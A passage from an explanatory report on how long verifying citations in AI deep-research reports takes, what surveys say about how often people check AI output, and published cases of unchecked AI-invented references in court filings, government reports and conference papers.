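On other texts, ordinary readers would not necessarily do worse than specialists. Checking whether a museum opened in 1986 or 1987 takes no training, and a careful reader with the right page open should nearly always succeed. The specialists also had an unusually long task. Each checked about 124 statements from technical reports, and the team had found in a pilot that attention faded over long sessions. A reader who cares about a single statement could well do better on it than a specialist working through a hundred.

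However, ordinary readers often miss errors they could have caught. Kim and colleagues' questions came from children's books of facts and mostly needed no expertise, and the sources were one click away. Participants still opened a source for only a quarter of the wrong answers, and most who opened one accepted the wrong answer anyway.

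## The time it takes to check a long cited report

The specialists who missed so many planted errors had one advantage over other readers of deep research reports, because the researchers had already picked out about 40 statements per report for them. Someone who starts from the report itself has all of its statements and citations to check, and the time this takes is an obvious reason not to begin.

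### How much there is to check

In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), Fan, Niu and colleagues collected 100 reports from each of four commercial systems and counted the pairs of statements and cited sources. A statement with two sources makes two pairs, so the count is the number of comparisons a reader would make to check every citation. Reports averaged 117 pairs for Qwen, 109 for OpenAI, 78 for Gemini and 25 for Perplexity.

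In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark with 144 research tasks, reports from OpenAI's o3 Deep Research averaged 5,298 words, compared with 4,076 from Qwen's system and 8,987 from Perplexity's. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 20 minutes just to read an OpenAI report of average length.

The number of citations depends heavily on the question. Reports from Asta, a research assistant for scientific literature, are between 1,500 and 4,000 words long and typically contain 74 to 78 citations, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). They cite the same papers repeatedly, so a reader can open a paper once and check several statements against it. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports averages from 4.4 citations per run for Mistral 3.5 to 20.6 for Claude Opus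 4.8 on a much narrower task, finding published measurements of how calcium binds. A hundred citations is therefore a fair round number for a broad report, but far too many for a narrow one.

A reader who follows every link will still leave some statements unchecked. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that some claims rely on a source cited earlier, because reports don't repeat a citation for every claim. In one example, a sentence about the efficiency of solar cells has a citation, but the next sentence, which explains the efficiency, has none. The reader has to work out which source supports such a sentence before checking it.

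### Half a minute for an easy check

The easiest checks compare one claim with one short passage. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, timed three annotators as they judged whether the cited text supported claims in AI summaries of English news stories. They took 31 seconds per claim when the summary cited whole passages, 14 seconds when it cited the exact words, and 9 seconds with a third system that cited even shorter extracts.

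Each system supplied 255 claims, but not the same ones. The annotators judged 68% of the claims fully supported for the system whose claims took longest to check, and 89% for the one whose claims were quickest to check. A person can stop reading once they find support but otherwise has to read to the end, so better-supported claims may account for some of the time saved. Still, the results fit the point in *Verifiable by Construction* that a citation alone leaves the reader to find the relevant part of the source.

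In *HoT* (2025), people decided whether an AI's answer to a question was right. They took 62 seconds on average, or 47 seconds when highlighting marked the key facts in the question and the answer. They didn't have to look for a source, so reading and thinking can take a minute even when the evidence is already on the screen.

People may not spend much longer than that on a whole answer. Participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviewed a chatbot's response for an average of 81 seconds before evaluating it, or 55 seconds if the chatbot had first asked them clarifying questions. At Guan's 31 seconds per claim, 81 seconds is enough to check two or three claims.

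### Two to three minutes with a list of links

A web agent is an AI program that clicks through websites to carry out a task, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) timed 14 people as they checked such agents' answers, half of which were wrong. Each person did eight tasks, with up to five minutes for each, and had to submit the right answer whether or not the agent had found it.

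In four of the tasks, participants saw the answer with ordinary links to the pages the agent had visited. In the other four they used HANSEL, a tool that selects the pages behind the answer and highlights the relevant parts in red. It also restores each page as the agent saw it, including any filters and sorting. Participants could read a log of the agent's steps in both cases.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
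|---|---|---|
| Average time, correctly finished tasks | 167.7 seconds | 130.4 seconds |
| Correct final answers | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Participants' confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saved is unlikely to be due to chance, and it was about the same when the researchers included the tasks that people got wrong. The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence. When the agent was wrong, participants corrected it in 19 of 28 attempts with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with links. Confidence rose much more than accuracy did. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps and then accepted its answer.

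An analysis of 96 agent runs shows why a list of links is slow to use. The agents visited an average of 5.2 pages per task, but only 2.2 of them mattered for the answer. The rest were dead ends, such as abandoned searches and login pages, so a reader who opens every link will waste more than half of the visits. Even a useful link may open the page without the filters the agent had set. In about a quarter of the correctly finished tasks with links, participants went straight to a browser and did the search themselves.

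A deep research report has an advantage over such a list because it attaches most sources to particular statements. But the reader still has to find the right passage in the source, because an ordinary link doesn't mark it.

The participants came from one university, and half of them studied or worked in computing and engineering. They operated the software by remote control over Zoom, which may have slowed them down. A researcher had asked them for correct answers and watched them work. The five-minute limit cut off slow checks, and every task had a single definite answer, so checking an open-ended statement probably takes longer than two to three minutes.

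### Hours for a hard one

Some statements in a report combine the findings of several papers, so a reader cannot confirm them from any single passage. Huang and colleagues, who ran the test with specialists, found in a pilot that checking one such statement could take hours and that a single report could contain hundreds of checkable statements.

The project took more than 400 expert-hours in total and produced verdicts on 944 statements. For the 621 statements in the main test set, the experts spent about two thirds of their time on the first pass, which they did without AI help. Two thirds of 400 hours is roughly 17 minutes per statement if the team spread the time evenly over all 944, and 25 minutes if nearly all of it went on the 621. An ordinary citation should take less time to check, because the team favoured doubtful statements and the experts had to look beyond the cited page.

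In the pilot, performance also declined after the first few statements of a long session. Knowledge of a neighbouring field was often not enough. For example, a specialist in training language models by trial and error was often slower and less accurate when checking a report about models that look up documents.

Sometimes the reader can't get the source at all. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a program that checks the citations in scientific manuscripts. The program found the full text of 57.6% of 992 references, from 86% in computer science to 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy online. The program took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, usually spending most of that time fetching papers. In a trial on eight manuscripts, its verdicts matched a human annotator's 71% of the time, so it can suggest where to look but can't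 replace the reader's judgment.

### A full check of 100 citations

The measured times give very different totals for a report with 100 citations.

| Time per citation | Source of the figure | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 seconds | Guan's news claims, with whole passages cited | 52 minutes |
| 168 seconds | Zhang and colleagues' tasks, with source links | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 20 minutes | Estimate from Huang and colleagues' first pass | 33 hours |

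Whether a full check is worthwhile depends on how much time the report saved. Measurements for deep research reports are hard to find, but *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, offers a rough substitute. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of AI-produced work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an analysis of how researchers measure the time AI saves, reports that the work takes a professional 404 minutes by hand.

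If a report also saves 404 minutes, checking every citation at 31 seconds each leaves nearly six hours of that saving. At 168 seconds each, about two hours remain. At 20 minutes each, the check takes five times as long as writing the report by hand.

Real reports contain a mix of easy and hard citations. Suppose that 80 of a report's 100 citations take 31 seconds each to check, 15 take 168 seconds and 5 take 20 minutes. The easy ones then take 41 minutes in total, the middle ones 42 minutes and the hard ones 100 minutes, or about three hours altogether. More than half of that time goes on the five hard citations. A tired reader will be tempted to skip them, although they support statements that combine several sources, and AI reports tend to overstate the evidence in such statements.

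Lijo calculates that the time spent on review alone limits GPT-5 to working 3.6 times as fast as a person on the *GDPval* tasks. When an expert also redoes the work that fails the review, the figure falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

### What a spot check can find

A reader without three hours can check a sample. If a share p of the citations is bad and the reader checks n of them, then

chance of finding no bad citation = (1 − p)ⁿ

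If 5% of a report's citations are bad, a reader who checks 10 at random has a 60% chance of finding no bad ones (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60), and a reader who checks 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). A reader would have to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The formula is exact only if the reader picks citations at random, always spots a bad one when checking it, and has an unlimited number to pick from. In a report with 100 citations, 5 of them bad, the chance of finding no bad citations is slightly lower, at 58% after 10 checks and 32% after 20, and 45 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

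The other assumptions matter more. If checking a bad citation exposes it only 60% of the time, about the rate at which Zhang and colleagues' participants corrected wrong answers with ordinary links, a reader who makes 20 checks will find none 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). Readers also don't choose citations at random, and someone who picks the links that are quickest to open will probably do worse than the formula predicts.

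A spot check works best on a very bad report. If 20% of the citations are bad, which is possible given the rates audits have found, 10 random checks will find at least one bad citation 89% of the time. A clean result is less informative, because even after 20 checks without a fault, the reader can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of the citations are bad.

Checking only a sample also leaves most of the errors in place. If 5 of 100 citations are bad, a reader who checks 20 will find one on average and miss four. Finding one is mainly useful as a reason to check the rest or to stop relying on the report.

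### When a check pays

A check pays when the loss it can be expected to avoid is greater than the cost of the time:

chance that the statement is wrong × chance that the check exposes the error × loss if the error stays > cost of the check

Suppose that 5% of statements are wrong and that a check always exposes the error. A 31-second check is then worth doing if an undetected error would waste more than about 10 minutes (31 seconds / 0.05). A 20-minute check is worth doing only if the error would waste more than 400 minutes. This calculation uses the chance that a statement is false, which can be much lower than the chance that its citation is bad.

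Lijo derives a similar condition for a whole draft. In the main example, finding an error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average. Repairing it takes 10 minutes, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later, so finding it saves 590. The first minute of looking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an existing error, so it saves an average of 590 / 5 = 118 minutes multiplied by the chance that the draft contains an error. That minute saves more time than it takes if the chance of an error is above 1 in 118, or 0.85%.

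In this model, a person who checks for the ideal length of time stops when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%, whatever that chance was at the start. A better AI therefore shortens the check but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. The exact result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that a draft has at most one error that matters.

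By this standard, skipping a check is often reasonable. Someone who reads a report on medieval bridges out of curiosity loses almost nothing if a date is wrong. But a reader who will choose a medical treatment based on one sentence should check that sentence, even if it takes an afternoon. They can ignore the other 99 citations if those don't affect the choice.

The calculation requires a rough idea of how often the AI is wrong, and a reader who never checks has little way of getting one. To show with 95% confidence that an AI's drafts are wrong less than 0.85% of the time, a person would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Lijo also gave an AI reviewer instructions that understated the error rate by a factor of ten. It checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.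 People may react less sharply, but they too have less reason to check if they think errors are rare.

### When the reader passes the report on

The condition leads to a different result when someone else bears the loss. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst has apparently saved another 28 minutes, but whoever relies on the two wrong figures will bear the loss.

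Suppose that a statement has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that a check takes 168 seconds and exposes an error 60% of the time. On average, the check saves time if an error would waste more than 93 minutes. If an error would waste only 15 minutes of the reader's time, skipping the check is sensible. If the reader forwards the report to 20 colleagues and the error wastes 15 minutes for each of them as well, the total loss is 315 minutes and the check is clearly worthwhile. But a reader who considers only their own 15 minutes will still skip it.

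American law has a similar test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, including harm to other people. Under that test, not checking a report's sources can be reasonable for a private reader but negligent for someone who sends the report to others.

Checking also takes less time overall if the sender does it instead of the recipients. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that every later reader who wants to verify a text has to repeat the work. If the full check takes three hours, 20 careful recipients would spend 60 hours on work the sender could have done once. Recipients may also assume that the sender has already done it. A sender who has checked only a few figures can name them in a minute, so that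 recipients know where to begin.

Some recipients will find a report harder to check than its sender would have. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists paywalls, unreliable internet connections and the price of mobile data among the things that make an AI's answers slower and more expensive to verify. A nurse at a rural clinic may have to pay for a cited paper, or take the report's statement on trust, when a researcher with a university library can open the same paper in seconds.

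## Surveys and interviews: what people say about checking

Surveys can cover checks that don't appear in click logs, such as asking a colleague. They can also cover the reasons people give for not checking. People report far more checking in surveys than researchers have observed.

### A third of people say they often click

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The polling company YouGov ran it online between 5 June and 15 July 2025. On average, 54% of respondents had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the past week. Of this group, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the links in such answers, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

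The Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, considers these answers broadly in line with web-tracking data, citing the Pew study. That is hard to accept, because Pew found a click on a source in only 1% of visits to a page with an AI summary. Suppose everyone sees the same number of AI answers. If the 33% opened a source for just one answer in ten, and nobody else ever did, the overall rate would be 3.3%. For a rate of 1%, "often" would have to mean once in 33 answers.

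The gap is smaller if people also counted clicks on the ordinary results below the AI answer. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 27% of searches with an Overview led to a visit to an outside website. Someone who regularly reads the Overview and then opens an ordinary result could honestly say they often click through.

Among people who trusted AI answers, 46% said they always or often clicked the source links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. One would expect the opposite if doubt were the main reason for opening a source. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may use the links to learn more rather than to test the answer, or that people who click come to trust the answers because the sources match. Some people who distrust AI answers probably skip them altogether and so have nothing to check.

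### Chatbots as a source of news

A year later the Reuters Institute put a similar question to people who get news from chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 countries said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media.

These percentages include people who never use the service for news, and only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Among those users, 42% said they always or often clicked through, according to the trade publication Press Gazette, with a range from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The 4% and the 42% therefore count the same answers, first as a share of all respondents and then as a share of those who used chatbots for news (0.09 × 0.42 = 0.038).

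Survey respondents also gave their reasons for clicking. Of the chatbot users who clicked through, 51% said they wanted more detail, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media. Chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source. A click from a chatbot may therefore be a somewhat better sign of checking than a click from a search page, though wanting more detail is still the most common reason.

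### Do daily users check more?

Jarboe (2026), in *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers*, reports figures from the market research firm GWI. Half of the people who use AI Overviews daily click the sources, compared with 14% of occasional users. One possible explanation is that experience makes readers more careful.

But these are shares of people, and daily users have many more chances to click. Suppose everyone clicks a source in 1% of the Overviews they see, and the figures count people who clicked at least once in a month. Someone who sees 69 Overviews that month has a 50% chance of being counted (1 − 0.99⁶⁹), and someone who sees 15 has a 14% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Both of GWI's figures could then come from readers who all click at the same rate. If GWI asked about usual habits instead, the difference could be real, and the word "click" would have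 the same problem as "often".

### Two thirds of workers have relied on AI without evaluating it

The most quoted figure on workers comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). When asked how often at work they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information", 34% of employees who used AI said never, 24% said rarely, and 42% said sometimes or more often.

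The headline figure of 66% combines the last two groups, so it includes people who did this once or twice. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 66% of employees trust AI output without checking it, as though this were their normal practice.

In the same survey, 56% of employees said they always, or most of the time, verified the accuracy of AI output before using it, while 40% did so rarely or sometimes and 4% never did. The survey's answers are consistent, since a person who verifies nine outputs in ten has still relied on one without evaluating it. But a journalist could cite them to claim either that two thirds of workers don't check AI output or that most workers usually do.

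*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a lower rate from a survey by the consulting firm EY, which found that fewer than one in three users verify AI-generated content. In Germany, the figure was 27%. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between these results and the 56% figure.

Training seems to increase both critical engagement with AI and complacent use of it. In the Melbourne study, 53% of employees with AI training said they regularly engaged critically with AI, compared with 40% of those without. The trained group also reported more complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), even after adjusting for how often people used AI. In a statistical model of critical engagement, knowledge of AI had the strongest positive association, while trust in AI had a negative one. The Reuters Institute found that trusting readers clicked more, but clicking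 is a less direct measure of checking than critical engagement is.

### What knowledge workers do and why they stop

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked about specific tasks instead of general habits. They recruited 319 people through Prolific who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described about three real tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They said yes for 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%).

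That share may be high because the researchers first explained critical thinking with examples, such as verifying the accuracy of code. Critical thinking also covers much more than checking facts. In the written answers, 114 people described comparing the output with outside sources. One nurse, for example, checked a pamphlet ChatGPT had written for newly diagnosed diabetics against the hospital's guidelines. Only 23 people described assessing the sources the AI cited.

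The ratio of about five to one matters for interpreting click data, because a log of citation clicks would have missed most of these checks. It can't be applied directly to AI summaries, though, because many of the tasks involved no facts to look up and some of the AI answers probably had no links.

Participants who had more confidence in the AI were less likely to report critical thinking. They rated on a five-point scale how well they thought the AI could do each task, and each additional point was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking (coefficient −0.69, e^−0.69 = 0.50). Each additional point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds. These are correlations, but they suggest that people who could do the work themselves are the most likely to examine it.

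Lee and colleagues also counted the obstacles that people mentioned:

| Obstacle | People who mentioned it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, or reliance on it | 83 | Asking ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional |
| Difficulty improving a poor answer | 72 | The AI kept suggesting the same wrong fix for a program |
| Difficulty judging the answer | 58 | Translation or mathematics the person didn't know |
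| A task that seemed trivial | 55 | A summary of meeting minutes |
| Lack of time | 44 | A sales representative with a daily quota |
| Somebody else's responsibility | 11 | Marketing text that colleagues would verify |

Fewer people mentioned lack of time than trust, which is surprising because a careful check can take a long time. But the two are hard to separate, because someone who expects the answer to be right has little reason to spend time checking it. The second obstacle comes at the last step of a check, when people may notice that something is wrong but be unable to fix it.

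### Researchers and their shortcuts

Interview studies with users of deep research tools seem to be scarce. The closest is *Learning from AVA* (2026), which examines a research assistant for development policy built on World Bank material. The assistant's citations point to specific pages, and 17 of the 20 interviewees gave this feature the top score for usefulness. They described it as a quick way to find the evidence, and some had developed checking routines over time.

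The interviewees also relied on the World Bank's reputation. Reputation is a sensible way to judge whether a document is sound, but not whether the AI has reported it correctly. A reader who accepts a statement because it links to a respectable institution will miss any error the AI introduced.

People outside research also use shortcuts to check AI output. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), one respondent normally reads through the results and looks further only "if something seems off". Another searches Google for reputable sites that agree with the AI. This can catch an invented fact, but it is less useful when the other sites have copied the same mistake. Respondents also wanted to know how often AI is wrong. One said that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

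Academic researchers have professional reasons to check citations, yet some admit that they don't. In the *GhostCite* survey (2026), 13 of 75 researchers who used AI said they cited papers it had suggested without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected that a submission contained an invented reference. When respondents came across a suspicious reference, 44.4% verified it privately or ignored it, so even a check that finds a problem may not help anyone else.

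These samples are small, but respondents are less likely to exaggerate when their answers go against their interest, and the true rates may well be higher.

### Why the reports and the records differ

The wording explains part of the gap. Words like "often" and "sometimes" don't specify a share of cases. A person who sees 50 AI answers a week and opens a source for two may remember clicking every week and call that "often", although the rate is 4%. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) offers a better model. It has reviewers rate how thoroughly they verify each of seven kinds of citation, on a scale from "I do not verify them" to "I verify them in almost all cases", and at least the top of that scale refers to a share of cases.

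Memory probably adds to the error, because people are more likely to remember tracing a strange figure than reading an answer and accepting it. People may also count an intention to check as a check. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), participants described in writing how they had looked for information. Three reflections mentioned an intention to verify it but described no verification. These participants might still have reported on a questionnaire that they had checked.

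People are also expected to say they check, particularly at work, where admitting that they don't can sound like negligence. The University of Melbourne and KPMG kept their survey anonymous but warn that it may still understate complacent use. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the 2026 news survey, said in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that people may not remember what they do, or may report what they think is socially desirable.

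Self-reports can also understate checking. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey in which scientists recalled one episode each, points out that people who write brief answers may leave out checks they made. The count of 23 people who mentioned cited sources in Lee and colleagues' study is therefore a minimum.

Surveys and click records disagree partly because people reasonably count second searches and conversations as checking, and click records don't cover these. But people must also over-report how often they click, because the surveys that asked specifically about links produced high figures too.

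### Rare checks, saved for important questions

Both kinds of evidence could be right if people rarely check overall but often do when an error would matter, which is how respondents describe themselves. One person in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* said they often check the links when using the information "for a consequential task". Many of the Reuters Institute's respondents said they verified answers about health or politics. In Lee and colleagues' study, 116 of the 319 workers gave possible bad outcomes as a reason for thinking critically.

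The habit is far from universal, though. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. Agreement averaged 3.41 for the statement that they often double-check and 3.12, close to neutral, for the statement that they fact-check only when something seems obviously false.

The overall click rate limits how large the effect can be:

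highest possible click rate on important questions = overall click rate / share of questions that are important

If 5% of Overviews answer important questions and readers click a source in 1% of all Overviews, they click in at most 20% of the important ones, and that assumes they never click in any others. At an overall rate of 3%, about what the field experiment implies for desktop users, the limit is 60%. If only 1% of Overviews matter much to their readers, readers could be clicking a source in every one of those, even at the 1% overall rate. The click records are therefore consistent with readers who check sources carefully, but only on a small share of their questions.

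Deciding what to check based on the stakes would also reduce harm more than it would reduce the number of errors, because high-stakes statements aren't necessarily more likely to be wrong.

To find out whether people check AI answers more when more depends on them, researchers would need browsing records and survey answers from the same people. They could compare how often a person opens a source or runs a follow-up search after asking about a drug dose and after asking about a football score. The topic is only a rough guide to the stakes, because many people look up diseases out of curiosity. Researchers could also ask people, just after randomly chosen AI answers appear, how much depends on the answer. If people check selectively, each person's checking rate should rise steeply with the stakes they report.

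Exaggeration would be simpler to measure. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), participants used a chatbot to help them judge whether statements were correct, then immediately reported how many they had verified, from none to all. Because the number of statements is known and the memory is fresh, comparing such answers with a log of each person's searches and clicks would isolate the part of the gap between reported and actual checking that comes from people giving the approved answer.

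## Published cases in which unchecked AI citations were passed on

Lawyers, prosecutors, consultants and researchers have all issued documents with AI-generated references that nobody had checked, although people say they are most careful with AI answers when an error would matter. Errors matter in a court filing or a report for a government because whoever signs it is responsible for its contents.

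These cases can't show how often checking fails. When an author deletes an invented reference from a draft, nobody else hears about it, so only the failures become public.

### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about false AI-generated material. Under its rules, a case normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, so an accusation from the other side isn't enough.

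The database of AI hallucinations in legal filings had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves.

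The quarterly count has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. These add up to 1,390, but the database grew by 1,644 over roughly the same period, so about 250 of the new entries must be older cases that Charlotin found late. More cases from this autumn will probably be found later, which would make the latest drop smaller than it looks.

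People can skip checking AI output even after someone has pointed out an error, as happened in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 legal-fee dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer revised a brief with a generative AI tool and did not verify the citations. In January the defendants told the court that the brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims. The next day the lawyer admitted using AI and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

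According to Brinsa, this lawyer led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had its own AI policy and had trained over 200 of its staff. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm.

Other lawyers have defended challenged citations without checking them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, two New York lawyers defended their citations by submitting copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. In June 2026, Masnick reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them.

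Some penalties are much heavier. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes, as So (2026) reports in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*.

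### A prosecutor's nonexistent precedent

Governments have also published invented references. The US "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025 needed corrections, as Ansari (2026) mentions in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. A court judgment records most of the steps in a British case from 2026.

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, decided to continue a case against a boy over an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. The written reasons cited a 2024 case, *R v J*, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. On 7 October, more than five months after that, the CPS disclosed the reasons to the boy's lawyers, who discovered that *R v J* does not exist. By 15 October the prosecutor had signed a statement admitting the error. Bot Mutiny's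 *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) sets out this sequence from the judgment.

The judgment does not mention AI, but the Guardian understands that the prosecutor searched the internet and got an AI summary containing the fictional case. If so, the prosecutor relied on the summary for a decision about a child's prosecution and never read the cited case, which did not exist.

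*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error made no difference to the outcome. The judges did not indicate that they would take any action over it. The CPS said that it does not allow staff to make legal decisions with AI and that people must check for accuracy. It had already admitted putting invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal, and those errors came to light before the hearing.

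### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. According to letters the department later released, it had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte's staff also used it to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case.

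Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the department published it the same month. The errors therefore got past whoever reviewed the report at Deloitte and whoever read it at the department. The letters don't give the number of reviewers or readers.

Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors from outside Deloitte. He noticed more than a dozen made-up points attributed to colleagues, according to Accounting Times. For example, Deloitte had cited a book it attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford on five pages, and Crawford confirmed that the book did not exist. Rudge probably didn't need to follow a link to become suspicious, because specialists know which books their colleagues have written.

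A journalist took the concerns to the department on 22 August, and the department asked Deloitte for an answer that day. Deloitte apologised for what it called poorly transcribed citations. According to the department, Deloitte did not tell it that AI was the cause, although Deloitte mentioned its use of AI in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. Deloitte acknowledged that its staff had broken an internal policy on telling clients about AI.

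The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and CFO Dive reports that it did. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that the new version left out more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. If so, the findings never depended on those references, and a reader who took them as evidence was misled about how the firm reached its conclusions.

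Such cases continued after the scandal. In June 2026, the AI-detection company GPTZero found many invented references in a report on AI by KPMG, one of Deloitte's main competitors (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI…*).

### A hundred invented references at an AI conference

GPTZero also scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted in 2025. Its staff then checked the references that the software had flagged and identified 100 as invented, in 53 papers. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, but neither their reviews nor any checks by the papers' own authors had kept the invented references out.

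Ansari classified 66 of the references as entirely made up and 27 as mixing real and false details, for example by citing a real paper with the wrong authors. Some should have been easy to catch, such as one that listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". But four had a working identifier that led to a real but different paper, so a reader who only tested the link would have found nothing wrong.

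Most of the 53 papers had one or two invented references. A reviewer who spot-checked a few entries in a list of 40 would probably have missed them.

Ansari also found one of the invented references in an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the entry from that version and reproduced it, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) warn that Google Scholar and reference managers can supply faulty entries too, so a nonexistent reference doesn't prove that the writer who cited it used a chatbot, though it does suggest that the writer never opened the source.

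### How common invented references are

Several studies have counted invented references in whole collections of papers, which gives a better idea of how common they are than individual scandals do.

| Study | Papers examined | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million, from four archives | 0.21% to 1.91% of references by August 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842, from three language-technology conferences | In 0.28% of papers in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025 |
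| GPTZero's scan, described by Ansari | 4,841, from NeurIPS 2025 | In 1.1% of papers |

In the largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers searched databases for the titles of 111 million references. Even before ChatGPT, a small and steady share had no match, mostly because of formatting faults or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase above that level as invented. The increase was smallest on bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints, and largest on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. The researchers estimate that the four archives studied took in about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

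Sakai and colleagues' figure is a minimum, because they checked only references that appeared to cite work from their own field's conferences or the preprint server arXiv. The rate was highest at the most recent conference they studied, at 3.7% of papers. Invented references have also increased in computing education, where *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

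The percentages in the table have different denominators. Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv was 0.39% of references. If each paper had 40 references and the invented ones were scattered at random, about 15% of papers would contain at least one (1 − 0.9961⁴⁰ = 0.145). The true share would be lower if the invented references were concentrated in fewer papers.

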